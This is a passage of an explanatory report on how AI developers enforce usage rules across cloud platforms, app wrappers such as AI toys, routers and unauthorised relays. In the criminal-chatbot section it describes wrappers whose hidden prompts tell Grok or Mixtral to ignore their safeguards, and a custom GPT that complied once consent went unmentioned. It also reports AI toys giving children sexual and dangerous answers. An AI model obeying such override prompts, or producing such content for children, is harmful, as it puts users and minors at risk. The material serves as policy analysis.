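The detector flags 180 of the 200 violators and misses 20. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,800 innocent users, or about 100 people. Of the roughly 280 users it flags, about 64% are violators.

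If the developer can tell users apart, it can block only those 280, which would include about one innocent person for every two violators. If it sees only the company's key, it cannot tell whether the flagged requests came from 280 people or from one persistent user. It can suspend the company, which cuts off about 500 innocent users for every violator, or leave the account open and let all 200 violators continue. It can still refuse individual requests that its classifiers catch in real time. It can also ask the company to find the people responsible, which the company can do only if it has kept records of who sent each request.

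The result also depends heavily on how common violations are. If the assistant had only 20 violators, the same detector would catch 18 of them and flag about 100 innocent users, so only 15% of the flagged users would be violators. Reviewers could clear most of the innocent users by reading what they wrote, but only if someone had stored it. Zero retention therefore makes it harder both to catch violators and to avoid punishing innocent users.

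End-user identifiers are the usual solution. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies to create them by hashing each user's email address or username. Hashing turns text into a code that is hard to reverse and is always the same for the same text. It protects users' identities only moderately if the company uses a common method without adding a secret, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them and look for matches.

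According to OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5, if a company's account repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If this continues, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole company's access to the model. With user identifiers, it can instead block only the user responsible when it is highly confident of a violation. It uses these blocks mainly against suspicious requests about biology and chemistry. Requiring high confidence should mean it blocks fewer innocent people, but presumably also lets more violators through. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so mistakes are hard to correct.

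OpenAI recommends that companies assign identifiers to their users but does not require it, and it has to trust companies to assign them honestly. A company could give all its users the same identifier, or give a blocked user a new one. Blocked users can also sign up again with a different email address. OpenAI asks companies to prevent this, but a company cannot stop a blocked user from moving to another application.

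Longer chains make identifiers less useful to the developer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the web hosting company's gateway passes each identifier to whichever company serves the request. If a customer uses a GPT model on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft receives the identifier and runs the monitoring, so OpenAI may never learn that the user exists. OpenRouter warns customers who send no identifiers that all their requests will share one identity, so a provider that blocks one user may block the customer's whole account.

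Anthropic has a more detailed system for companies that pass on access to Claude. A platform can create an "application" profile for each individual user of its product, or a "passthrough" profile for each company to which it resells access, and attach that profile to requests. It can also send a customer a link to a verification portal. The system could show Anthropic which of a reseller's customers caused a problem, and perhaps who that customer is, which a hashed email address would not.

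### What companies publish about enforcement

Outsiders cannot replace the invented numbers in this example with real ones. OpenAI's account of safety in ChatGPT describes how the company detects and reviews violations, but not how many people it bans or how many appeals succeed. The Amazon, Microsoft and Google documents explain when a customer might lose access, but not how many customers have. None of the four companies gives the share of violators its detectors catch or the share of innocent users they flag.

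This fits the low scores for use after release in Wan and colleagues' 2025 transparency index. Cloud platforms make the transparency gap harder to close. Even if Anthropic published every ban on its own service, complete figures for Claude would also have to include bans on Bedrock, where Amazon receives the alerts and suspends the accounts.

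## Applications built on another company's model

A cloud platform usually passes a customer's request to the model unchanged. The maker of an application wrapper adds its own instructions to every request and can change the reply, so it has much more influence over whether the model developer's rules are followed.

### The path of a request

A talking teddy bear might run on a model that its maker pays for through a developer's API. When a child asks the bear where to find matches, the request goes through five steps.

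1. The toy records the question, and software turns the speech into text.
2. The toy maker's server adds a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that comes before every conversation. It usually also adds what the child and the bear said earlier.
3. The server may run a moderation check, which scans the text and blocks certain topics.
4. The server sends everything to the developer. The model writes a reply, which the developer's own classifiers may stop.
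5. The toy maker may check the reply before the bear reads it aloud.

The toy maker controls every step except the fourth. It can tighten the developer's rules by using the system prompt to limit the bear to stories and games, or by blocking any mention of matches. It can loosen them by telling the model to play a character with no limits. It can also skip both checks.

The developer's safeguards in the fourth step apply whatever the toy maker does, but they suit a general audience. A model should refuse to help anyone build a bomb. It should tell most adults where people keep matches if they ask, but the same answer could endanger a child. A children's product therefore depends heavily on the wrapper's own safeguards.

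System prompts do not reliably impose rules. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on 200 real computer-security incidents, with and without a written policy in the prompt. For actions that needed approval, the policy text made GPT-5.2 more compliant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less compliant. A developer who switches the model behind a wrapper may have to retest the wrapper's instructions.

### What the maker of a wrapper must do

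OpenAI does not require approval for ordinary applications, so their makers have to apply its rules themselves. OpenAI forbids exposing minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content, or to sexual or violent role-play involving them. It bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but allows companies to build toys for young children on its models. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its own chatbot but accepts products for minors if their makers follow additional guidelines. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors.

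The rules on high-stakes uses affect what a company can build. The human review that Anthropic requires for loan decisions also applies to personal tax advice, so a tax app built on Claude can explain how a deduction works but cannot tell a user which deductions to claim until a person has reviewed the advice. Where the law permits, a health insurer can let Claude approve a doctor-ordered treatment without human review, but a person must review a refusal. OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and medicine without human review. It bans tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

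Anthropic requires the makers of public-facing chatbots to disclose that users are interacting with AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI forbids its customers from claiming that an AI holds professional credentials.

### The teddy bear

In November 2025 PIRG, a US consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives and pills and how to light matches. It also discussed sex in detail in conversations that, according to AFP, lasted up to an hour.

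The researchers had raised the subject of sex themselves. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) reports that they thought children were unlikely to use the same words or ask the same follow-up questions, but were surprised that the bear kept introducing new explicit topics.

On 14 November PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy. OpenAI's stated reason was "violating our policies", according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys for a time.

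It is unclear what OpenAI knew before then. FoloToy had an account, so its requests presumably reached OpenAI's servers along with a system prompt describing a toy bear. OpenAI's classifiers may have flagged nothing, since much of what Kumma said would have been acceptable in a conversation with an adult. OpenAI announced no action until PIRG published its findings.

Kumma soon went back on sale. FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. By March 2026 the company was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have lied, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also have bought access through another company, in which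 case OpenAI might not have known.

PIRG tested Kumma again for its November 2026 report. This time the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). OpenAI's suspension may have contributed to the improvement, but the bad publicity and the interruption in sales may have too.

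### How easily a toy maker can sign up

PIRG also tested how developers vet the companies that build on their models. In the test, published in March 2026, it signed up with five developers under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.," according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG wanted to build and whether the product was for minors.

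PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in under 15 minutes each, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Anthropic's question did not stop PIRG, but Anthropic allows products for minors, and the answer could still help it decide which accounts to monitor. Google's lack of questions is harder to defend because Google bans such products outright. PIRG found at least five toys on sale that claimed to use Google's Gemini models.

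A developer may also be unable to tell whether a toy uses its model. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny had given sexually explicit answers. The Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI responded that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and saw no API activity from the company's domain. If the bunny did run on an OpenAI model, Alilo had either reached the model through another company or used an account that OpenAI could not connect to Alilo, and in either case OpenAI had no obvious account to suspend.

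Alilo said at the time that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review. PIRG retested the bunny for its 2026 report. The toy, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, still gave sexually explicit answers and also told researchers where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. A stuffed panda from GoLabs failed in similar ways. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test before release could easily have missed the problem.

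PIRG found these failures in two of the seven toys it tested in 2026. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), a January review of three other toys, found that 27% of their outputs were unsuitable for children. Its testers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The two results are hard to compare because PIRG's researchers kept pressing the toys for serious failures.

After the 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). Shops can impose this penalty without knowing which model a toy uses. On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent testing shows that they are safe.

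### Criminal chatbots and a campaign bot

FoloToy probably did not want its bear to talk about sex. Other companies and individuals build wrappers specifically to get around a developer's rules.

WormGPT went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 as a chatbot that would help criminals. Its creator had built it on GPT-J, an open model, and shut it down two months later after a journalist identified him. Other people then sold chatbots under the same name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) describes two that the security company Cato Networks investigated. Both were available through Telegram and wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request.

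One seller, who began advertising in February 2025, appeared to be using xAI's Grok through its commercial API. Simonovich got the chatbot to name its model and reveal its system prompt, which told Grok to ignore its safeguards. The other seller's chatbot, advertised since October 2024, appeared to run on Mixtral, which the French company Mistral has published for download. Its hidden instructions told it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would.

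A chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence, since models often get this wrong. The instructions mentioning Mixtral are stronger evidence because the seller had little reason to include the name unless the service used that model. If Simonovich is right about both services, the seller using Grok needed only an API account and some hidden instructions to start a criminal service. xAI could close that account, though the seller might open another. Mistral would have no account to close if the other seller was running a downloaded copy. Simonovich does not report a response from either developer.

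An earlier case involved a wrapper with an openly political purpose. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot for a political committee supporting Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The chatbot imitated Phillips. OpenAI already banned political campaigning, but it acted only after The Washington Post wrote about the committee.

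### An audit of custom GPTs

These cases reveal little about how common violations are. The largest systematic test covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure with hidden instructions, documents and connections to other services. OpenAI is unusually well placed to enforce its policies on custom GPTs because it hosts them and reviews each one before it appears in its GPT Store. Even so, *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* reports that TechCrunch journalists found many that seemed to break the store's rules.

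Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules at the time, which prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, academic dishonesty and compromising other people's privacy. They found the GPTs by searching OpenAI's store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking". They used GPT-4o to write five direct requests for each GPT, based on its description, that might lead it to break the relevant rule. GPT-4o also judged the replies, and the researchers classified a GPT as non-compliant after a single violation.

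They classified 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) as non-compliant. The rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. Many of the cybersecurity violations depended on the request omitting information. One GPT refused to write a monitoring tool when the request said the target had not consented, but provided technical guidance when the request didn't mention consent.

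The automated judge agreed closely with a human on a sample of 40 replies. The researchers had also planned to use deceptive requests, such as ones framed as fiction, but dropped them when three of the authors could barely agree on which replies to those requests broke the rules.

The researchers deliberately searched for GPTs likely to break these rules, so the 58.7% figure is not an estimate for the whole store. It also depends on how they interpreted the policy. For example, they counted a finished essay as academic dishonesty, although the user might never hand it in. On the other hand, five short requests would miss any GPT whose safeguards fail only in a long conversation, as those of the bunny and the panda did.

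To find out where the violations came from, the researchers sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They could repeat the test for 688 GPTs, of which 382 had been non-compliant. For 348 of those 382 (91%), ordinary ChatGPT also gave at least one reply they counted as a violation. They concluded that most violations come from the base model and that customisation mainly amplifies them. A few romantic GPTs added something new, such as links to outside companion services.

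This conclusion understates the responsibility of the people who built the romantic GPTs. OpenAI's rule banned GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship, so builders broke it by making a product for that purpose, while an affectionate reply from ordinary ChatGPT did not break it. The comparison better supports the narrower claim that these models did not enforce the rules by refusing, so a builder who wanted to comply would have had to add their own restrictions.

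Both models are now old, and OpenAI's current usage policy doesn't list romantic companionship among its prohibitions, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's GPTs. OpenAI's response is more informative. The researchers emailed OpenAI their evidence, and five days later it thanked them and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many. Two weeks after that, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone.

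Cost does not explain this well. The whole evaluation cost $10.06 in model fees, a little over a cent per GPT. OpenAI could run something similar for less, though it would still have to pay people to check borderline cases and handle appeals.

Testing a chatbot's replies also misses violations elsewhere in the product. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 "Actions", which let GPTs exchange data with other services. Several Actions collected passwords or other sensitive information that OpenAI forbids them to collect. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what data they collected.

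### Who finds the violations

Outsiders (a consumer group, a security company, journalists and academic researchers) exposed all of these cases. The cases therefore do not show how many violations model developers catch themselves. A model developer that notices a violation can close the account without telling anyone, and it has little reason to publicise the customer's name. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers to protect minors and takes action against developers who break its rules, but it gave no figures, so it may have removed many toy makers or very few.

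The public cases are also a skewed sample of violations. Outsiders can more easily find violations in a toy, which PIRG can buy and record, than in an insurer's internal software, where PIRG cannot check whether a person reviews the refusals. Journalists are also more likely to cover a toy bear that talks about sex than a tax app that gives advice without an accountant. Even for toys, outsiders test only a small part of the market. The groups that wrote to Amazon found more than 50 AI toys on its US site, about seven times as many as PIRG tested.

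The cases do support a more limited criticism of OpenAI. It could suspend both FoloToy and Delphi, but did so only after someone else had drawn public attention to each product. Its own monitoring had either missed the problem or not led to action in time.

Developers' rules also restrict some of the outside testing that exposes such violations. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they broke OpenAI's terms by automating conversations with custom GPTs, because OpenAI offered no permitted way to test them at scale. OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to bypass its safeguards. Someone who buys a toy and talks to it probably risks little, since they may have no account with the developer to lose. A group that builds its own test bear through an API, as PIRG did, could lose its access.

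## Model routers and gateways

A toy maker that loses its OpenAI account can try to buy the same model from a router. The router has its own account with OpenAI and sells access to customers that OpenAI may know nothing about.

### How a router works

A customer opens an account with the router, buys credit and receives an API key. The customer's program sends a request that names a model, such as a version of GPT. The router checks the key and the balance, chooses a company that serves the model, replaces the customer's key with its own and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back to the customer and deducts the price from the credit. To switch from GPT to Claude, the customer usually only has to change the model's name in the request.

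Several companies may serve the same model. Vercel's *OpenAI models* advertises "automatic failover across providers", which means the gateway tries another provider when the first one fails. A customer's requests to one GPT model could therefore go to OpenAI and, minutes later, to Microsoft.

Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that OpenRouter offers more than 300 models at the developers' own prices and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add credit. In May 2026 its annualized revenue was more than $50 million. If all of that came from the fee, customers were adding about $900 million in credit a year. In August the payments company Stripe announced it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

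OpenRouter, not its customers, normally holds the contract with the developer and is responsible for what happens under its account. OpenAI also requires API customers to ensure that their end users follow its technical documentation. A router can promise this but has little control over whether it happens, because many of its customers are software companies with users of their own. Some routers let customers supply their own API keys, in which case the customer keeps its contract with the developer and the router only forwards the traffic.

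### What each company sees

When OpenAI serves a routed request itself, it receives the text, the router's key and any end-user identifier sent with the request, and it can run its usual classifiers on the text. It doesn't see who paid the router, and it may not be able to tell whether the request came from a hobbyist or from an app with 10,000 users. If the app sends no identifiers for its users, blocking one user can cut off all 10,000.

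The router can see a customer's requests to competing models, which no developer can. Suppose someone asks GPT how to make a nerve agent, is refused, and sends the same question to Claude, Gemini and a dozen open models. Each developer sees one bad request, which might come from a curious student, while the router could see all fifteen in a row. If someone splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different model, the router could see all the pieces.

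Whether a router can detect the pattern depends on what it checks and stores. If it runs no classifiers and keeps no prompts, then after the last answer is sent it has only billing records, which show which models a customer used and when but reveal little about what the customer wanted. Many customers would prefer such a router, for the same reasons that banks and hospitals object to developers retaining their data.

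### From reviewing applications to reviewing routers

OpenAI used to closely review what people built on its models before letting them launch. According to its usage policy changelog, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet or Instagram post generators, and the next month it added detailed requirements for judging applications case by case. By March 2022 the process was called "App Review".

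OpenAI then dropped the system in two steps. From 25 October 2022, companies still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, provided they followed the rules. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

The change replaced a check before launch with monitoring afterwards. A reviewer can only judge what a company says it will build, and may miss a teddy bear that starts talking about sex forty minutes into a conversation. Monitoring can in principle catch that, but it works well only if OpenAI can tell whose behaviour it is monitoring, which is difficult when requests come through a router.

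On 21 October 2026 OpenAI brought back prior approval for these companies. Since 20 November, anyone who operates a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models", has needed OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI does not require approval "solely because an application integrates OpenAI models to power its features". It now reviews the seller rather than the use, which it reviewed in 2021, since a router's customers can put the model to any use.

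The usage policy does not define direct access, and some products are hard to classify. A chat app that lets users choose between GPT, Claude and Gemini and type whatever they like has its own interface, like an application, but does much the same job as a router. A company that runs gateway software only for its own employees probably needs no approval, because employees are not third parties in the usual sense.

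It is also unclear how the rule applies to routers that buy from a cloud platform. EasyRouter, which the head of the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile launched in May 2026, offers more than 40 models at 15% below list price. Its founder says it has official connections and is a certified partner of Amazon's and Google's clouds. Huxiu argues that OpenAI could demand approval even if EasyRouter got its GPT models from a cloud. That is probably right for Bedrock, because Amazon's customers promise Amazon to follow the model developer's policy. But only Amazon would have the right to enforce that promise, so OpenAI would have to persuade it to act.

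### What an approved router must do

*OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that approved companies must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and address suspected misuse, and align enforcement across their services. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the announcement as "Broad access through consistent standards".

A router leaves the model's trained refusals intact, and OpenAI still runs its own classifiers on requests that reach its servers. The router's operator can therefore probably contribute most to the first duty by knowing its customers.

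The duty to investigate will be a greater burden on routers. Since June 2026, OpenAI has given account holders a dashboard that shows blocked requests by end-user identifier, according to its *Changelog* for the API. A router that sends identifiers can use the dashboard to find the customer behind a series of blocks. To decide whether that customer is a criminal or a toxicology teacher, someone at the router has to read the prompts or at least ask the customer about them, and asking is the only option if the router doesn't store prompts.

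The third duty could close the gap that FoloToy may have used. If OpenAI suspends a toy maker and tells the approved routers, they can refuse to serve it. Huxiu reads the announcement more broadly, to mean that a user banned on one site may not use another. EconoTimes describes a narrower duty. A ban on individuals across sites would be hard to run with the identifiers OpenAI recommends. If OpenRouter and Vercel each hash email addresses with their own secret, the same person has a different code at each company. To match users, the companies would have to share names or email addresses, or stop using separate secrets. Matching works better for a registered company such as a toy maker, which has a name and a product on sale.

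Huxiu also reports that OpenAI promised to base enforcement on documented conduct and to keep it proportionate. A company that has lost access can get a new hearing if it changes its behaviour or safeguards enough to resolve the original concern. OpenAI gave no details of how this would work.

### Anthropic's rule on resale

Anthropic's policy forbids customers to "resell, proxy, or otherwise provide access to Claude through unauthorized means". It also mentions "authorized resellers", so resale with permission is allowed, but it does not describe how a router gets that permission.

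The clause specifically names routing requests through consumer subscriptions and misrepresenting "the product or client being used". Subscribers pay a flat monthly price for personal use, while API customers pay for every request, so someone who buys subscriptions and divides their capacity among customers can undercut Anthropic's API. The requests of everyone sharing a subscription also look to Anthropic like those of one heavy user. A router might misrepresent the client by making its traffic appear to come from Anthropic's own coding program.

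Two other clauses affect routers that do have permission. Anthropic forbids giving access to anyone it has banned, which a router can obey only if it knows who its customers are and whom Anthropic has banned. Anthropic also forbids providing Claude to end users in violation of its regional restrictions. Besides customers located in an unsupported region, these exclude companies headquartered there and companies that people or organisations there control or majority-own, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). A router can estimate where a request came from using its IP address, but it has to ask a customer for documents to find out who owns it.

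OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce than Anthropic's against a router that operates openly, because OpenAI has to show only that the router sells direct access without approval. Anthropic's clause depends on what counts as "unauthorized", which an outsider cannot determine without seeing the router's contract.

### A router with anonymous customers

Both companies assume in their rules that a router can find out who its customers are. But customers of the router b.ai can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, according to Huxiu, and they get a discount for paying in the cryptocurrency USDT. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, launched b.ai on 1 May 2026 and advertised one API key for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Chinese models. By early July it had more than two million users and had processed up to 18.7 billion tokens (word fragments) in a day.

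b.ai could comply with part of the rule while keeping its customers anonymous. A customer who logs in with the same cryptocurrency wallet every day is recognisable, so b.ai could turn the wallet's address into an identifier and send it with each request. OpenAI could then block that customer. b.ai could also run classifiers, keep logs and investigate suspicious wallets. Huxiu concludes that b.ai must either change drastically or give up GPT because anonymity and accountability are incompatible, which is too strong for this part of the rule.

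A customer banned from b.ai can create a new wallet in a minute at no cost and return under the new address. b.ai has been giving new users 500,000 free points, so the returning customer even gains some credit. b.ai has no obvious way to prevent this without asking for a phone number, a bank card or an identity document. It also could not recognise a customer whom another router had banned. The ownership rule for Claude would be even harder to enforce, since a wallet address doesn't show who controls a company.

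So b.ai could probably keep anonymous accounts and still meet the first duty and much of the second, but it could not meaningfully meet the third. It might limit anonymous customers to models with less dangerous capabilities and ask for identification before selling access to the strongest ones. OpenAI would have to accept this compromise, and nothing in its usage policy indicates whether it would.

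### Safety measure or commercial control

OpenAI says it wants consistent safeguards wherever people access its models, and the scope of the rule fits that explanation fairly well. The rule covers the services where OpenAI knows least about the end user and where the user can ask for anything. It exempts ordinary applications, including writing and coding assistants that compete with ChatGPT for customers. OpenAI would have had reason to include those if it mainly wanted to hold back competitors.

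Huxiu favours a commercial explanation. Many Chinese resellers get their access from pools of stolen or shared accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price, which takes sales from OpenAI. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI offers such companies approval, rather than trying to shut them down, because it finds them useful. They reach people who cannot easily pay OpenAI directly and take on small, risky customers. Once approved, they can also watch for anyone using GPT's outputs to train a competing model, a practice OpenAI restricted more explicitly in the same update. Huxiu admits that some of this is speculation.

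Lost sales are a weak explanation for the part of the rule that affects OpenRouter, which charges list prices plus a fee. If OpenRouter pays OpenAI the usual rates, OpenAI loses little or nothing on each request. OpenAI already had grounds to close stolen accounts in the account pools, and the pools' operators are unlikely to apply for approval. The rule may still help OpenAI act against them, because OpenAI no longer has to prove where a reseller's accounts came from.

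A better commercial argument is that requiring approval gives OpenAI bargaining power over routers. Routers make it easy to leave OpenAI, since a customer can move to Claude by editing one line. They can also steer undecided customers towards whichever model they prefer. OpenAI can now withhold approval from these companies, and its usage policy sets no criteria or deadline for the decision. Even if OpenAI never abuses this power, routers will be aware of it when they negotiate prices. Requiring approval could also protect large routers from smaller competitors that cannot afford investigators.

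PIRG easily signed up with OpenAI as a toy company, which also weakens the safety explanation. If a careful router turns someone away, that person could probably open an account with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI would at least see that person's requests under a separate account, which is a real advantage for monitoring, but it is asking routers to know their customers better than it knows many of its own.

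OpenAI's decisions on applications would be better evidence than the wording of the rule. A refusal to a router with strong safeguards, or an approval with conditions about prices or competitors' models, would support the commercial reading. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 20 November, but names no company that OpenAI has approved, refused or cut off. It adds that existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions, so a router whose contract contained such a permission may not have needed a new decision. OpenRouter and Vercel both listed new OpenAI models dated 4 November, two weeks after the announcement. OpenAI was evidently not winding down sales through routers at that point, though the listings don't show what either company had agreed with OpenAI.

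## Unauthorised resale of model access

A relay forwards requests to a model, as a router does, but without the developer's permission. A programmer in Beijing might pay one in yuan over WeChat, receive a key, and use it to send requests to Claude through an account that someone registered abroad. Anthropic sees that account and the address of the relay's server, but it has no contract with the programmer. If Anthropic notices a forbidden use, it can ban the account, but the relay can switch to another.

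Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to resold access if the relay actually sends the request to Claude. Tests suggest that some relays do not.

### The rules that relays get around

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers access in China or Russia. Anthropic's restrictions also depend on who owns a company, and Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) reports that they cover employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, so someone who works for a Russian company is not allowed to use Claude even in Germany. Nationality is not a criterion, but Meduza reported in October that users said they lost their accounts after an identity check showed a Russian passport.

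A relay gets around the location rule by putting its server in a supported country, and the ownership rule by using an account in somebody else's name.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the exclusion of Chinese users to the US government, but Anthropic says it chose to exclude them itself, for national security reasons. The difference matters because someone who breaks a company's rule usually risks only losing their account, while breaking an export control can be a crime.

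In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*). Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later.

### Suppliers, pools, relays and buyers

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a market with four layers. Merchants sell bulk-registered accounts and virtual payment cards. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts behind a single connection. Relays buy capacity from the pools and sell it to the public, with invoices and customer support. The fourth layer is the buyers, who are mostly individual developers, start-ups and mid-sized software companies. Many operators run both a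 pool and a relay. Lenhard relies partly on forum posts and works for a company that researches this kind of fraud, so the outline is more trustworthy than the operators' boasts about their earnings.

The pools also hold accounts for consumer products built on a developer's model, such as coding tools, so the maker of an application wrapper can unknowingly supply model access to a relay.

Some access is stolen. In January 2026 the news site Techzine covered a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which attackers hijacked AI servers left exposed to the internet. They began trying to exploit servers within hours of the servers appearing in scan results. The victim pays for the stolen usage, and the developer may see only an increase in an ordinary customer's traffic.

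Resellers in China make little effort to hide. The Information reports in *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that, according to one occupant of a Beijing office building, six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, found resellers advertising on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. Chainalysis, which sells crypto-tracing tools, surveyed 100 such services and found that 40% accept cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after US companies release new models, though Chainalysis cannot confirm why.

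### How relays can charge so little

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers pay as much as 70% to 90% below official prices. Lenhard found even larger discounts. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60, a 98% discount. (Lenhard's article converts this to 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, which would make the relay more expensive than Anthropic. The correct figure is 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage.) The ten cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard tracks had median discounts of 94% or more.

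Resellers cannot charge these prices if they pay the developer in full. Some operators collect free sign-up credits, use stolen cards, or split one flat-rate subscription among several customers, leaving the developer or the cardholder to bear the cost. Uren adds that some relays also sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's replies, including private data, to Chinese companies that train models, and that some charge for a leading model while sending the requests to a cheaper, inferior one.

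### Why there are two server counts

In September 2026, news reports gave two figures for the number of relay servers, about 10,800 and 80,000. Both come from the network-intelligence company Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, explains that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and that the number later grew to more than 80,000.

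Team Cymru found that 9,456 of the 10,867 relays in the first group ran a program called sub2api, and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Sub2api converts subscriptions into API access and bills each user. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down most of the market.

Neither figure is a count of businesses, because one operator can run many servers and a few friends could install the software to share a subscription. But the totals show that the practice is too widespread for a developer to deal with one relay at a time.

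Team Cymru also found that seventeen relays sent about 81 GB directly to Anthropic's API over eight days and received about 1.4 GB back. The researchers thought this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but they could not see the text exchanged. Ordinary programming could produce the same imbalance, since a coding assistant often resends a long file or conversation to get a short answer.

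### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic comparison of relays, which it calls shadow APIs, with official services. The researchers began with code published alongside papers at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one relay. By searching GitHub for the relays' addresses, the researchers identified 17 relays used in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

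They then tested three popular relays on eight models, giving the relays and the official services the same questions. The largest difference was in Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which was 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each relay, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. Other results were much closer. One relay averaged only 2.64 points below the official services on mathematics and science.

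A relay using the advertised model might still score low because it changed the settings or cut answers short, so the researchers also used a fingerprinting method. They asked each model a fixed set of questions and found the known model whose answers were most similar. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Two relays that sold GPT-5 appeared to be using GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. In a check with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

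These two headline numbers are separate findings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the 47-point gap, passed the fingerprint test on all three relays, so the gap probably had a cause other than model substitution, or the test missed the substitution. Four of the 11 failures matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which makes little sense as a way to save money. The evidence of cheating is strongest for cases like GPT-5. The study covers only three relays, and the models it tested are now old.

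*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 relays, using factual questions that these models answer correctly and cheaper ones tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay-model pairs had switched between suspicious and normal, so a relay that passes one test may fail the next.

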